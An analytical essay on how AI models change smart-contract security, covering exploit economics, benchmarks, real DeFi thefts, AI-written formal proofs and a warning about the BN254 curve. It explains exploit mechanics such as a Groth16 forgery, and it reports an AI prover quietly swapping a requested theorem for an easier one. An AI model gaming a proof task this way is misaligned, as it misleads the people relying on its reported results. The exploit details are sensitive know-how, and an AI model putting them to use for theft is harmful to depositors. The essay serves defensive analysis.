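Suppose a scan costs c and finds an exploitable flaw with probability p, and the contract holds a sum V. A thief who can take everything gains pV – c on average. An honest researcher gets a bounty worth a fraction b of V, and so gains bpV – c. They break even at:

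thief: V = c / p

researcher: V = c / (b·p)

With a $3 scan, one flawed contract in a thousand and a bounty of 10%, the thief breaks even at $3,000 and the researcher at $30,000. Gervais and Zhou assume that both scan every new contract and that each wins the race half the time. This doubles the thresholds to $6,000 and $60,000. The average result per scan then looks like this:

| Money in the contract | Thief | Researcher |
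|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | –$0.50 | –$2.75 |
| $20,000 | +$7.00 | –$2.00 |
| $100,000 | +$47.00 | +$2.00 |

Between the two thresholds, scanning makes money for thieves but loses money for researchers, so those who work for bounties won't scan those contracts. If flaws are a hundred times rarer, as they may be in carefully reviewed code, the thresholds rise to $600,000 and $6 million.

Xiao and colleagues ran an experiment that can be used to check these assumptions. On October 3, 2025, they had two models search 2,849 recently launched tokens with no known flaws, again on a copy of the blockchain. GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 in all. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. That rate, about one flaw per 1,400 contracts, is close to the one in 1,000 that Gervais and Zhou assumed. A thief using GPT-5 would have made a profit of $218. A researcher paid 10% bounties would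 have earned $369 and lost about $3,100 overall.

A real researcher would have earned even less. The developers of one contract didn't answer the team's messages, and the team found no way to contact the developer of the other. A volunteer rescued the money at risk in the first contract and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the flaw in the second contract, a thief exploited it and took about $1,000.

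A profit of $218 wouldn't pay for the time needed to build the agent, so the danger to small crypto tokens was still modest. But costs were falling fast, with the median number of AI tokens needed for a successful attack down 70% over four generations of Claude models. The cheaper Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% on exploitation in CyberChainBench at $0.37 per case, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45. Keeping the strongest models away from thieves therefore removes only part of the thieves' ability to exploit contracts.

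The tenfold gap between thief and researcher is a simplification. A thief who expects to keep only 30% of the money breaks even at $20,000 instead of $6,000, and also risks prison. But bounties with a fixed cap favor the thief more as deposits grow.

Cheaper scans lower the range of contract values at which only thieves can profit from scanning, though the top of the range stays ten times the bottom. If the price of a scan falls from $3 to 30 cents, the range falls to between $600 and $6,000. This could greatly reduce the money exposed, as long as contracts above the range offer bounties and someone can still repair them.

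The larger simplification is that the "defender" in this model is an outsider who works for a bounty. The owner's position is much better. A scan before launch saves the whole sum V if it finds a flaw that a thief would otherwise have used. If thieves would have found half of all such flaws, the owner breaks even when V is $6,000, the same as the thief, but without having to win a race. For a contract that will hold $1 million, the first $3 scan is worth about $500 on average. Depositors get most of that benefit, which may explain why some owners still don't scan.

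Speed matters more after launch. For 19 past thefts, Gervais and Zhou worked out when the flaw first appeared and estimated how often their agent would have finished before the thief struck. The best model's chance is 46.5% if the scan starts at once and 21.0% if it starts a week late. A week's delay is therefore serious, since it removes about half of the benefit to the defender. Their summary shows a much larger drop, from 86–89% to 6–21%, because only the second range includes the chance that the agent finds no working attack at all.

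### Do the flaws run out?

If defects are finite, as Mozilla argues, heavy spending could eventually favor defenders, as long as a scanner has some chance of finding each flaw. Suppose a contract has five flaws and each scan has a 30% chance of finding any given one. After n scans and repairs, the expected number left is 5 × 0.7ⁿ. Ten scans leave 0.14 flaws, and 20 scans, which cost about $60 at Gervais and Zhou's price, leave 0.004. An attacker with the same model and a thousand times the budget would almost certainly find nothing.

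But the calculation fails for flaws that the model can't detect. All eight agents in Peng and colleagues' detection test missed the same four of the 22 thefts, and 26 agents missed both flaws in one of the EVMbench projects. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the part of that project containing them as secure. Running the same model again won't find such a flaw, though a better model might a few months later.

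An owner who can change a contract can scan it again with each new AI model and fix what turns up. Otherwise, the owner has to find every flaw before launch, while thieves can search the contract again with each later model. If each new model has a 1% chance of exposing an exploitable flaw and six come out every year, an unchangeable contract has a 17% chance of being exposed within three years. Only 153 of the 541 thefts in CyberChainBench hit contracts with an upgradeable design, so nobody could have installed a patch in the other 72%.

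Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by offering Mythos Preview only to selected users, through Project Glasswing. Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to be widely available within six to 12 months of May 2026. Developers of browsers and operating systems can use the delay to ship fixes. Nobody can fix an unchangeable contract, but the delay gives time to warn depositors, or for someone to take the money before an attacker does and then return it.

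The finite number of flaws in a contract is therefore a good reason to scan new code heavily, but a weaker reason to trust old code. A protocol that adds functions every few months, as Euler did, also adds flaws that only scans after each change can catch.

### Old contracts and hidden code

Several thefts in 2026 fit this pattern. Chainalysis traced $36.7 million in losses to contracts whose owners had never published the source code. It valued the largest theft, from Truebit, at $26.2 million. According to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors*, the others were from Trusted Volumes ($5.9 million), Aperture Finance ($3.2 million) and Ekubo ($1.4 million). Together, the four thefts account for about a fifth of the losses that Hacken's figures allow for contract flaws in the first half of the year.

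Truebit's old contract had an error in its price calculation. The thief chose inputs that created huge numbers of tokens for almost nothing, then sold them back to the contract for ether. The contracts at the other three failed to check a caller's permission, an input or a caller's identity. Peng and colleagues found that missing permission checks are among the mistakes agents catch most reliably, so a scan by the owner might well have found the flaw at Trusted Volumes first. A scan would have been less likely to help Ekubo, whose contract didn't verify who was calling it back, because only one of eight agents in their test detected a similar flaw.

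Attackers can study a smart contract even when its source code is withheld, because the compiled instructions are on the public ledger. Working out what those instructions did used to take a skilled specialist days. Chainalysis argues that AI can now partly automate this work across a whole blockchain, which it believes gives attackers a "structural advantage", according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*.

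Honest researchers have less reason to make the same effort. Several of the robbed protocols had excluded their unpublished contracts from their bug bounties, so b in the cost model was zero. An outsider who wanted a reward would have lost money on a scan, however much the contract held. A protocol can fix this by publishing the code or at least extending the bounty to it. Publishing also makes the code easier for thieves to read, but in these four cases keeping it hidden didn't stop them.

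### Did the thieves use AI?

The blockchain keeps a complete record of what a thief's program did, but it doesn't show who or what wrote the program. DL News' *Crypto hack with AI stand to make millions of dollars* reports that researchers find it hard to identify specific thefts that involved AI, although several experts were convinced that such thefts happen at scale. Direct evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as an AI company's records or files on a suspect's computer.

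The experts' main evidence is the pattern of attacks. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken told DL News that attackers were trying identical exploits on many contracts at once and probing thousands of contracts within minutes. He called this consistent with "scripted or agent-driven reconnaissance". An ordinary script would produce the same pattern, and attackers have used scripts for years. In Gervais and Zhou's tests, even the fastest model took almost six minutes per contract on average, so covering thousands in minutes would require running a great many agents at once. Attackers could do that, but they wouldn't need to if they were only trying one known attack on every contract.

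The evidence that AI was used in the Truebit theft is also indirect. One expert told DL News that the theft was a likely candidate for AI use, though nobody had confirmed it. Chainalysis reports that the same attacker had carried out a smaller theft days earlier, which suggests a systematic search for weak contracts, but a person could have run that search with conventional tools.

Anthropic's benchmark is some evidence that an AI agent did not carry out the Truebit theft alone. Of the Claude models that Cheng and colleagues tested, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview exploited Truebit in eight tries. The theft took place in January 2026, and the newest public Claude models in early March were still Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A public Claude model would therefore probably have failed without human help, though the thief may have used another company's model or done the difficult part personally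 with AI as an assistant.

Some widely available summaries attribute far more to AI than the evidence supports. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, ties more than $1.1 billion in losses over a year to AI tools. That is close to the total stolen from DeFi over a similar period, and most of those thefts by value didn't involve a contract flaw. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) attributes the KelpDAO and Drift thefts to North Korean groups that used AI to deceive people and search automatically for flaws. Software wrote both summaries, and the database carries a warning that they don't represent OECD's views. According to LayerZero's detailed account of the KelpDAO theft, the attackers got in through malware on a developer's computer, and the contract had no flaw for an AI to find.

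AI may well help thieves more by deceiving people than by reading code. The crypto exchange LCX, citing Chainalysis, reports that impersonation scams rose more than 1,400% in 2025, with criminals using AI-generated faces sold as ready-made tools. This figure does not measure contract security, but the scams add to the threat against developers and signers, whose mistakes have cost far more than code flaws.

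In the SCONE-bench tests, the amount AI models stole in simulation doubled every 1.3 months during 2025, and every 0.7 months among the newer models. At even the slower rate, real losses from code flaws would have grown about 24-fold in half a year. By Hacken's count, those losses hardly grew between the first and second quarters of 2026. Part of the reason is that the benchmark contains only contracts already known to be vulnerable, so a better model always finds more to take, whereas real thieves run out of badly protected money.

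The cost model more specifically predicts that cheap scans should lead to many more small thefts. The number of thefts fits this prediction, since TRM counted more than twice as many in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Their size fits less well, because the median loss in CertiK's data rose.

The benefit to defenders is even harder to see, because a flaw that a developer's agent finds before launch never appears on the ledger. One way to measure it would be to repeat Landsman and colleagues' count, in which thieves hacked about 4% of new protocols within six months of launch. If scanning before launch works, that share should be lower for protocols launched in 2026. It should be lowest among teams that can show they ran the scans, after adjusting for careful teams being more likely to run them.

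## Can AI-written proofs secure a small core of critical code?

AI-written proofs may be able to secure a small core of critical code, but Ethereum's developers have so far proved only parts of such a core. AI models now write proofs that used to take specialists years. Most problems have come from unproved code and from theorems that left something out or stated the wrong thing. In December 2026, a warning about a widely used piece of cryptography exposed another risk that remains even when the code and the theorem are both right.

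### A proved core and sandboxed edges

In his May 2026 essay, Buterin expects AI to write large amounts of hasty code, and he accepts more bugs where they do little harm. He wants most code to sit at the insecure edges and run in sandboxes, which give each program only the permissions it needs, while a small secure core manages everything else. The user's money and data would stay safe unless the core failed. He would therefore use AI to make the core smaller and safer, without adding features to it. He names Ethereum and operating-system kernels as cores, and hopes some hardware will become another.

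The Bybit theft shows that such a core would also need a trustworthy way to show people what they are signing. The web page that deceived Bybit's staff was an edge program in Buterin's sense, but a sandbox would not have prevented the theft, because the page was supposed to send transactions to the staff's hardware wallets. Nethermind attributes about 80% of 2025's losses to causes outside the blockchain, such as stolen keys and social engineering.

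### One version for people, another for machines

Programmers usually have to compromise between making code fast and making it readable. Buterin suggests writing two versions instead. AI writes the fast version in assembly, the elementary instructions that a processor carries out, and the other version only has to be clear. AI then writes a proof in Lean that both versions always give the same result. Users' computers check the proof once and run the fast version from then on, and people need to read only the theorem's statement.

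Addition shows what the proof contributes. The Ethereum virtual machine (EVM) works with 256-bit numbers, while the processor in Buterin's example handles 64 bits at a time. The readable version is a + b. The assembly version, from a project called evm-asm, uses 30 instructions to split each number into four parts, add them in pairs and carry any overflow to the next part. Some of the carries matter only if two parts add up to exactly the largest 64-bit number and another carry arrives from below. Random tests would meet that case about once in 10^19 tries, so a mistake there could survive any practical amount of random testing, whereas the proof covers every pair of numbers.

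Yoichi Hirai, who started evm-asm, argues for this method in zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*. He had wanted to try it for roughly ten years, but writing the proofs by hand would have taken too long. With AI agents, he was producing 200 to 600 code changes a day, often from his phone. When an agent makes a mistake, he writes, the proof gets stuck and the agent notices. *Part 1 of an explainer series on formally verifying DeFi in Lean* reports that an AI model completed proofs that had needed human help six months earlier.

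Hirai also prefers assembly to C because C leaves the results of some operations undefined, so a proof about C code must first show that the code never performs them. Writing in assembly also removes the need to trust a compiler, and it was a compiler bug that made Curve vulnerable.

### Why a STARK suits this method

Buterin's main example of a complicated program with a simple goal is the software behind STARKs, which are short proofs that a computer did a calculation correctly. Checking a STARK takes far less work than repeating the calculation. According to Lean's *ArkLib*, the plan is for future Ethereum nodes to validate blocks by checking proofs of this general kind instead of re-running every transaction.

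The software that produces and checks a STARK is long and intricate, but its main security property fits in one sentence. If the checker accepts a STARK for program P with input x and output y, then either P(x) = y or someone has broken the hash function that the STARK relies on. A reader can judge that property without knowing how a STARK works. It takes much longer to describe everything a lending protocol should do when prices move, borrowers default and administrators change the rules.

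The stakes are also unusually high, because a forged proof leaves little evidence. Hirai notes that if a program inside the proof system has a bug, investigators may see only numbers that mean nothing to them. For example, developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash recently patched a bug that could have let someone create fake coins in its privacy pool, but Bankless reports that they couldn't show that nobody had already done so.

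Other parts of Ethereum are harder to describe. A consensus protocol lets the network's computers agree on one ledger, and Buterin thinks its goals are about as hard to state as ever, but he thinks trying is worthwhile because bugs have been so common. He says even his theorem about a signature scheme, a much smaller component, is barely readable. Readers have to understand five conditions and the definitions they use.

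### What have developers proved so far?

Verifying Ethereum blocks with proofs instead of re-executing them takes several layers of software. A program checks a block against Ethereum's rules. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) is a simulated computer that runs this program and proves that it ran correctly. The zkVM describes each processor instruction with a set of equations called a circuit, and a proof system such as a STARK shows that the equations hold. A serious flaw in any layer could let someone prove a false result.

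| Layer | Project | Proved | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-checking program | evm-asm | Code for many individual EVM instructions | The routines that check a whole block |
| zkVM | SP1 Hypercube | 51 of 62 processor instructions, as counted in May 2026 | How the instructions work together, and how they share memory |
| zkVM | OpenVM | Circuits for two families of hash functions | Other components, and the translation of the circuits into Lean |
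| Proof system | ArkLib | Several building blocks of proof systems | A complete STARK implementation |

By late November 2026, *evm.asm*'s developers had proved the code for instructions such as addition and comparison, according to the project's description on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages. Each theorem also sets an upper bound on how many steps the code can take, which helps in setting the instruction's price in gas. But dozens of routines for reading transactions, accounts and blocks had not been proved, only tested against a reference program written in Python.

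The developers warn at the top of the page against using the project "for anything of value". They add that nobody has checked their model of the processor against the official one, but a later section describes proofs that link the two, so that part of the warning may be out of date. A more serious problem is that they wrote their own description of block checking by copying Ethereum's rules into Lean. They acknowledge that using it to show agreement with those rules is circular, and they are looking for an independent description.

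The developers are reconsidering their basic approach in light of Pancake, a formally verified compiler, and the current code may never go into use. *Proposal*, a post on an Ethereum forum, describes another approach, in which developers write the EVM in a formal language and translate it with CompCert, a formally verified C compiler. Hirai objects that code compiled with CompCert is slow. It runs about 10% to 20% slower than code from an ordinary compiler at moderate settings, and zkVM teams are trying to prove a whole block in a few seconds.

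Work on the EVM's rules is further along. Nethermind's *A Trustworthy Formal Model of EVM Yul in Lean* describes a model that passes 22,330 of 22,332 official tests, which makes it a plausible reference for such proofs. The auditing company Veridise reports that researchers have shown that most EVM instructions are equivalent to a formal specification when Ethereum's existing software runs on a zkVM. Gas accounting remains open, as do precompiles, which are special circuits that speed up common calculations. Between 60 and 100 precompiles might need separate proofs.

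ArkLib aims to verify the proof system itself. The *ArkLib* page on Reservoir points to a catalog of the protocols covered so far, with each one's main theorems, error bounds and known limitations. AI has also sped up this work. A researcher at zkSecurity, working part-time, took about six weeks to prove results about FRI, a component of STARKs. One AI model proposed intermediate claims, and another proved some and found counterexamples to others. The researcher had not yet merged the result into ArkLib.

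Some of the mathematics that these proof systems rely on is in doubt, which makes the proofs that assume it less reliable. In December 2025, the Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of Ethereum's development, told zkVM teams to put security ahead of speed. It set three milestones for the end of 2026, according to Brave New Coin's *Ethereum Shifts Focus From Speed to Security With New 2026 Deadline* (2025). The Foundation warned that many STARK-based systems depended on unproven conjectures that recent research had begun to disprove, according to the crypto exchange MEXC.

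Other proofs are still in progress. StarkWare, which builds STARK systems, described its proofs for the core instructions of its newer prover as nearly finished. Buterin reports that Lean implementations and proofs for consensus are under way. He also points to formal verification in two smart contract languages, Vyper and Verity, without claiming that either is complete. The smallest projects can already cover a whole contract. *evm-smith* presents 86 bytes of AI-written code for a simple token contract, with a Lean proof that the contract stays solvent even if another program calls it partway through a payment.

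### Theorems that prove too little

SP1 Hypercube is the zkVM of a company called Succinct Labs. In October 2025, Succinct and Nethermind announced that they had verified its entire core, which covers 62 processor instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, a review on an Ethereum Foundation website, found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them. The other 11 failed in several ways:

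| Problem | Instructions |
|---|---|
| No theorem | 3 |
| Unfinished proof | 2 |
| Unfinished proof of the wrong statement | 4 |
| Theorem with contradictory assumptions | 1 |
| Theorem that excludes some valid inputs | 1 |

The contradictory assumptions came from a copying mistake, which made the theorem apply only when a certain flag was both 0 and 1. No input meets that condition, so the theorem was true but proved nothing about the circuit. Lean accepted it because anything follows from a contradiction. The circuit turned out to be correct. The four wrong statements described loading a single byte from memory, although the instructions load two or four.

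The last failure hid a real bug. One jump instruction is supposed to add two numbers and clear the lowest bit of the sum, so 1,000 + 1 leads to address 1,000. SP1 didn't clear the bit, so it got 1,001 and rejected it. The theorem assumed the sum was already a multiple of four, which excluded the inputs that triggered the bug. An official processor test suite caught the mistake, and Succinct fixed it.

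The bug made the prover crash on some valid programs, which could have interrupted a service but would not have let anyone steal money. Compilers almost never produce the jumps that trigger it. The theorems showed that any step the circuit accepts is correct, which is the property that prevents theft. Nobody had tried to prove that SP1 could handle every valid program, but a blockchain that depends on a prover also needs the prover to keep working.

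Nethermind handled 41 arithmetic and logic instructions and got 40 right, while Succinct completed 11 of the other 21. The researchers found the contradictory assumptions and wrong statements by giving an AI agent the jump bug as an example and telling it to list every theorem with its assumptions and compare them with the processor's standard. AI can therefore help with the part of the work that Buterin leaves to people. Someone still has to ask for the check, and the review came seven months after the announcement.

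### Bugs where the proofs stop

Buterin reports two failures in libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library. In November 2025, a researcher found that it produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different computers. On some ARM processors, a fallback routine shifted bits by the wrong amount and corrupted a hash. The developers hadn't finished the proofs for that group of ARM routines. Elsewhere in the library, the code didn't handle a failed decryption, so a malformed message could crash the program.

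CompCert failed at a different boundary. In 2011, researchers found that it could generate an instruction with the number 44,432 in a signed 16-bit field, which can't hold a number that large. CompCert's model of the processor left out this limit because its developers expected the next program in the chain to catch the error. A core compiled with CompCert would depend on the model being right about details like this.

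Buterin sorts these cases into two groups. Either the developers proved only part of the code and the rest was worse than they thought, or they forgot an important property.

An AI prover may replace the theorem it was given with an easier one, a failure that human provers rarely need to worry about. Leanstral, a model trained to write Lean proofs, once did this with a statement Buterin had asked it to prove. Lean would accept such a proof because it is a valid proof of the easier statement. Axiom, the company behind the OpenVM proofs, guards against this with a program that compares the finished theorem with a reference statement. The comparison has to include the definitions, because a model that is allowed to redefine "valid signature" can make almost any theorem about signatures easy to prove without changing the theorem's wording.

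Buterin sees types, tests and proofs as versions of one method, in which programmers state their intention several times in different ways and a computer checks that the statements agree. A proof can show that fast code matches readable code, or that both satisfy a property. But he concludes that no proof can show that software is secure in the ordinary sense of never acting against its users' interests, because the intention exists only in people's heads.

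SP1's jump bug supports Buterin's view, since it was found when the official tests conflicted with another statement of the standard. Agreement between statements is weaker evidence of correctness when they share a source, as with the copied rules in evm-asm. Buterin concedes that ten EVM implementations could be provably equivalent and still share a flaw that lets a thief empty every account, though he considers that much less likely than such a flaw in one of today's implementations. If a single AI model writes the code, the property and the tests, it could repeat one misreading of Ethereum's rules in all three.

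He expects secure cores to disprove the old belief that bugs are inevitable. As worded, that hope is harder to defend, because a proof rules out only the bugs that its statement describes. It is reasonable for a STARK checker, where one sentence covers most of what matters, but much less so for a program whose purpose takes pages to describe.

### When the cryptography gives way

Cryptographic proofs have also failed with real money at stake. In early 2026, a thief took $2.26 million from FoomCash, a lottery that used zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the private facts behind it. Rekt News' *The Unfinished Proof* (2026) traces the theft to one omitted step in setting up the proof system, known as Groth16. Its checker accepts a proof made of three parts, A, B and C, when

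e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(L, γ) · e(C, δ)

Here e is a function that combines two points on elliptic curves, L depends on the claim, and the Greek letters are constants from the setup. FoomCash's contracts used the same value for γ and δ. A thief can then choose A = α, B = β and C = –L. The last two factors cancel, so the equation holds for any claim, including a claim to someone else's money.

A proof that Groth16 is secure assumes a proper setup, so it would have been correct but would not have protected FoomCash. A one-line test that γ and δ differ would have caught the mistake. The circuit's equations may have been fine, just as the Nomad bridge's code worked until its developers marked the wrong value as trusted.

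On December 6, 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation questioned a larger assumption, warning that BN254, an elliptic curve that many zero-knowledge systems use, "should now be treated as insecure" against ordinary computers, White reports. Tornado Cash, a service that hides the link between deposits and withdrawals, relies on the curve. To withdraw, a customer proves that they own one of the deposits without revealing which. Anyone who could forge that proof could take other people's money.

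Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, so the Ethereum Foundation told users to withdraw over the coming weeks without rushing. The service held about $491 million. Two other privacy tools that use the curve, Railgun and Privacy Pools, together held about $96 million. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that, according to the Foundation, ordinary wallets and Ethereum itself are safe.

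It is unclear how practical an attack would be. The warning didn't describe the weakness or estimate the cost of exploiting it. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Foundation, saw only a "material chance" that someone could drain Tornado Cash for much less than it holds, though he advised people to assume that well-resourced attackers could do it. A day earlier, Anthropic (2026) had announced jointly with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. US agencies had disclosed the findings on December 2 without naming the affected algorithms, so that disclosure doesn't show whether BN254 is among them.

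Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, adds that nine Bitcoin developers said on December 3 that they knew of no concrete attack and had no private information. That is weak reassurance about BN254, because they spoke before the warning and Bitcoin's signatures use a different curve. Buterin wrote on December 6 that the curve Ethereum's validators use was "no longer comfortably safe", but he relied on unverified rumors.

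Depositors can decide whether to withdraw without resolving this. Someone with $10,000 in Tornado Cash who puts the chance of a theft at 1% would expect to lose $100 by staying, which is probably more than a withdrawal costs. An attacker who had to spend $50 million could likewise profit from attacking Tornado Cash but not Privacy Pools, which held about $9 million, unless the same computation worked on both.

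The warning would apply even if Tornado Cash's code had no bugs. A perfect proof about the contracts would establish that, if nobody can break BN254, only depositors can withdraw. That theorem would remain true after someone broke the curve, but it would no longer protect anyone. Buterin's sentence about STARKs is also conditional, but he states the assumption, which concerns a hash function instead of an elliptic curve. Halvorsen reports that Ethereum's developers have shifted their plans toward hash-based cryptography.

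The network's developers can replace the validators' cryptography in an upgrade, but Tornado Cash's depositors can't do the same for their contracts. A proved core that has to hold money for decades therefore needs some way to replace its cryptography, which brings back the risks of upgradeable contracts. A time delay on upgrades would limit those risks but leave broken cryptography in use for longer.

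## How far does the record carry over to other software?

The record carries over fairly well to small pieces of critical code and to break-ins that bypass the code, but it is a poor guide to large programs such as browsers. Contracts are easier to defend than most software in some ways and harder in others. A failure despite an advantage that other software lacks counts against the defense-dominance thesis elsewhere, but ordinary software may still do better where the failure came from a handicap it doesn't share. Likewise, a contract that stays safe because it is tiny is weak evidence that anyone can secure a browser.

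### Who has argued from contracts to software in general?

Few people have explicitly extended the smart contract record to other software, and the clearest example concerns attackers. Xiao and colleagues chose smart contracts for SCONE-bench because the money a thief can take gives each flaw a dollar value, which is hard to estimate for other programs. They argue that attacks on contracts and on ordinary software need similar skills, such as following a program's logic and checking extreme values, so they say the simulated thefts set a "concrete lower bound" on the economic impact of AI hacking in general. This is true in a narrow sense, since an agent that can steal $4.6 million from contracts can do at least that much damage. But the benchmark includes only contracts that thieves had already robbed, so it can't show how often a defender's code withstands an attack.

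Buterin's claim is about all software. He considers bugs in smart contracts especially frightening because North Korea can empty a contract that nobody can change, leaving the victims with no recourse. But his evidence that defenders are gaining comes from simple wallets and from software in general, not from the record of DeFi thefts.

Manuel Aráoz, who declared all of DeFi unsafe in May 2026, limited his claim to contracts. According to PYMNTS's *Security Chief Warns of AI's Outsized Threat to DeFi*, his reason was that defenders have to fix every bug while an attacker needs only one, which is equally true of a browser. Boosty Labs, a software development firm, says only DeFi treats AI bug-finding as a crisis because anyone can inspect a contract, while a bank's code is private. This may explain why DeFi differs from banks, but not why it differs from Firefox and Linux, whose code is also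 public. Xiao and colleagues doubt that private code will stay unstudied for long, as AI agents get better at working out what compiled programs do.

### Small programs, exact rules and rich owners

The biggest advantage of contracts is their small size. The rules of a 2024 review contest, Cantina's *uniswap-v4*, list the length of each file in version 4 of the Uniswap exchange. Runtime Verification's *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions* gives an average length for four projects under review in 2024. *SCDBench* (2026), a test for tools that reconstruct source code, sampled 600 contracts. For comparison, Open Hub counts the lines of code in Firefox, Debian counts them in Chromium, and OSTechNix counts them in the Linux kernel.

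| Program | Lines | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Median contract in the SCDBench sample | 441 | Source lines |
| Uniswap v4, core | 4,010 | Code only |
| Uniswap v4, surrounding contracts | 2,115 | Code only |
| Four contest projects, average | 5,342 | Solidity lines |
| Firefox | 32.7 million | Code only |
| Linux kernel 7.2 | 43.2 million | Every line in every file |
| Chromium 139 | 50.1 million | Code only |

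Firefox is about 8,000 times as long as Uniswap's core. Some of Firefox's code, such as 4.5 million lines of HTML, probably matters little for security. But its code in C and C++, the languages most prone to memory-safety flaws, is still almost 3,000 times as long as Uniswap's core.

Sherlock's *Audit Timeline* recommends about six days of review per 1,000 lines, or about 540 years for Firefox. A large team could divide the work, but then no reviewer would see how all the parts interact. The review would also be expensive. Uniswap's contest offered up to $2.35 million, depending on the worst flaw found. Uniswap (2024) reports that nobody found a critical one, so the contest rules capped the prizes at $1.15 million, or roughly $170 per line. At that rate, a contest for Firefox would cost $5.5 billion.

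Thieves have found flaws in contracts that several specialist firms had reviewed, which is a bad sign for making a browser safe by reading its code. Even Uniswap's small core had a critical flaw when OpenZeppelin (2024) reviewed it, though the developers fixed it before launch.

Contracts are also easier to test than software such as browsers. They run on a precisely defined virtual machine and behave repeatably, so defenders can replay an attack exactly and check their repair against it. A browser flaw may appear only when two tasks run in a certain order, or only on one kind of processor. Browsers also depend on many processors, operating systems and graphics drivers, and they have to interpret fonts, images, video and scripts from any website, whereas a contract's inputs are mostly numbers and addresses. If defenders fail with contracts, they should expect more trouble with software that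 is harder to test.

Some owners also spend heavily on security. Uniswap's fourth version had nine audits and a $15.5 million bug bounty. Aave Labs reports about 345 days of review and a $1.5 million security budget for the fourth version of Aave, a lender it develops. According to *Aave V4 Security Funding*, a proposal to Aave's token holders, auditors quoted less than expected because the new code was smaller and more modular.

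But these are among the richest protocols. More than half of the protocols in Landsman and colleagues' sample launched without an audit. A theft through the core code of Uniswap or Aave would therefore be much stronger evidence against the thesis than another theft from an unreviewed startup.

### Instant payouts and slow repairs

Thieves have more reason to look for flaws in smart contracts than in other software, because they can take money from a contract at once and nobody can reverse the payment. The rate of theft from contracts therefore overstates how often thieves would exploit ordinary software with the same number of flaws.

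This reassurance applies only to attackers who want money. The most dangerous attacker in *d/acc* is an AI that hacks computers to take control, and a slow payout wouldn't deter it. Smart contracts face determined attackers, so they may be a better guide to that threat than ordinary software, which criminals have so far found less profitable to attack.

Defenders of other software can usually repair it after release. Google, for example, has released weekly security updates for Chrome since 2023, according to *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026). In September 2026, it began releasing a new version of Chrome every two weeks instead of every four. Dan Guido, a co-founder of Trail of Bits, told Motherboard that smart contract developers can't put out a contract and add security as they go. Uniswap's fourth version, for example, consists of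 contracts that nobody can upgrade.

Speed matters because Chrome's developers put a fix into the public code before it reaches users, as Chrome for Developers' *Fresher features, faster fixes* explains. Attackers can study the fix and work out the flaw. If an attacker needs three days to do this and fixes arrive evenly through the cycle, the share of fixes that leave users exposed is:

(days between updates – 3) / days between updates

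This is 89% with updates every 28 days and 57% with weekly updates. Users then remain exposed for at most four days, whereas a flaw in an unchangeable contract stays exploitable for as long as the contract holds money.

Other software gets this advantage only if its users install updates quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an assessment by AI experts, warns that the time available to address a flaw after its disclosure has shrunk to days in some cases. A machine that its owner updates once a year can stay exposed to a known flaw for months, which makes it more like a smart contract than like Chrome.

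Contracts also have to interact with strangers' programs. Anyone can write a contract that calls others in any order, often with a flash loan. Uniswap's fourth version also lets outside developers attach their own code, called hooks, to its pools. Trail of Bits' *Building secure Uniswap v4 hooks* (2026) reports that two projects, Cork and Bunni, lost more than $20 million between them through code written around hooks, and that neither theft involved a flaw in Uniswap's core. Browsers run strangers' programs too, on nearly every web page, so this handicap distinguishes contracts from software such as payroll systems more than from browsers such as Firefox.

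Contracts are also harder to defend because many are new and some have anonymous developers. Thieves hit most hacked protocols within six months of launch, while Firefox and Linux have had decades of repairs. Anonymous developers can be impossible to warn about a flaw. Both problems make the record look worse than it would for established software. The two kinds of software may become more alike if more companies ship code in a hurry, since *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that AI coding assistants can introduce flaws into widely used applications.

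### What a list of thefts leaves out

Attackers prefer targets that hold more money, so losses can rise while security improves. If a protocol holds $100 million and has a 2% chance of losing it all in a year, the expected loss is $2 million. If developers halve that chance while deposits triple, the expected loss rises to $3 million. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount their agents could steal depended mainly on how much a contract held and had no meaningful correlation with any of their measures of complexity. A large loss is therefore weak evidence that a contract's code was unusually bad.

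Dividing losses by total deposits corrects for growth, but not for thieves changing targets. If rich protocols become harder to rob, thieves may turn to poorer ones or to the people who hold the keys. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* describes how advanced cryptographic code used to be protected by accident, because few people understood it and simpler contracts often held more money. AI has made such code easier to learn, and the first two known attacks on zero-knowledge circuits in use came in 2026. Both exploited setup mistakes that, according to zkSecurity, an AI model finds when given a simple prompt.

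zkSecurity, which sells audits and an AI auditing tool, also says that attacks on smaller projects are rising exponentially. The counts it cites from the security firm PeckShield don't clearly support this. They rose from 16 hacks in January to about 40 in April, stayed there through June and reached 50 in August, when losses were about half of July's. Many small thefts could mean that rich protocols are safer, that attacks are cheaper, or both.

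Ordinary software may have been protected in a similar way. Studying an obscure logging service for weeks made little sense if the reward was uncertain, but Xiao and colleagues expect AI agents to examine any code that leads to valuable assets. So the relative scarcity of attacks on ordinary software doesn't prove that it is better built than smart contracts.

A list of thefts also omits the attacks that failed. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) lists 135 incidents from the first half of 2026, with losses totaling $939.86 million. In 20 of them, the thief exploited something that an earlier public audit had covered. The researchers acknowledge that, without data on protocols that nobody robbed, this count can't show whether audits work.

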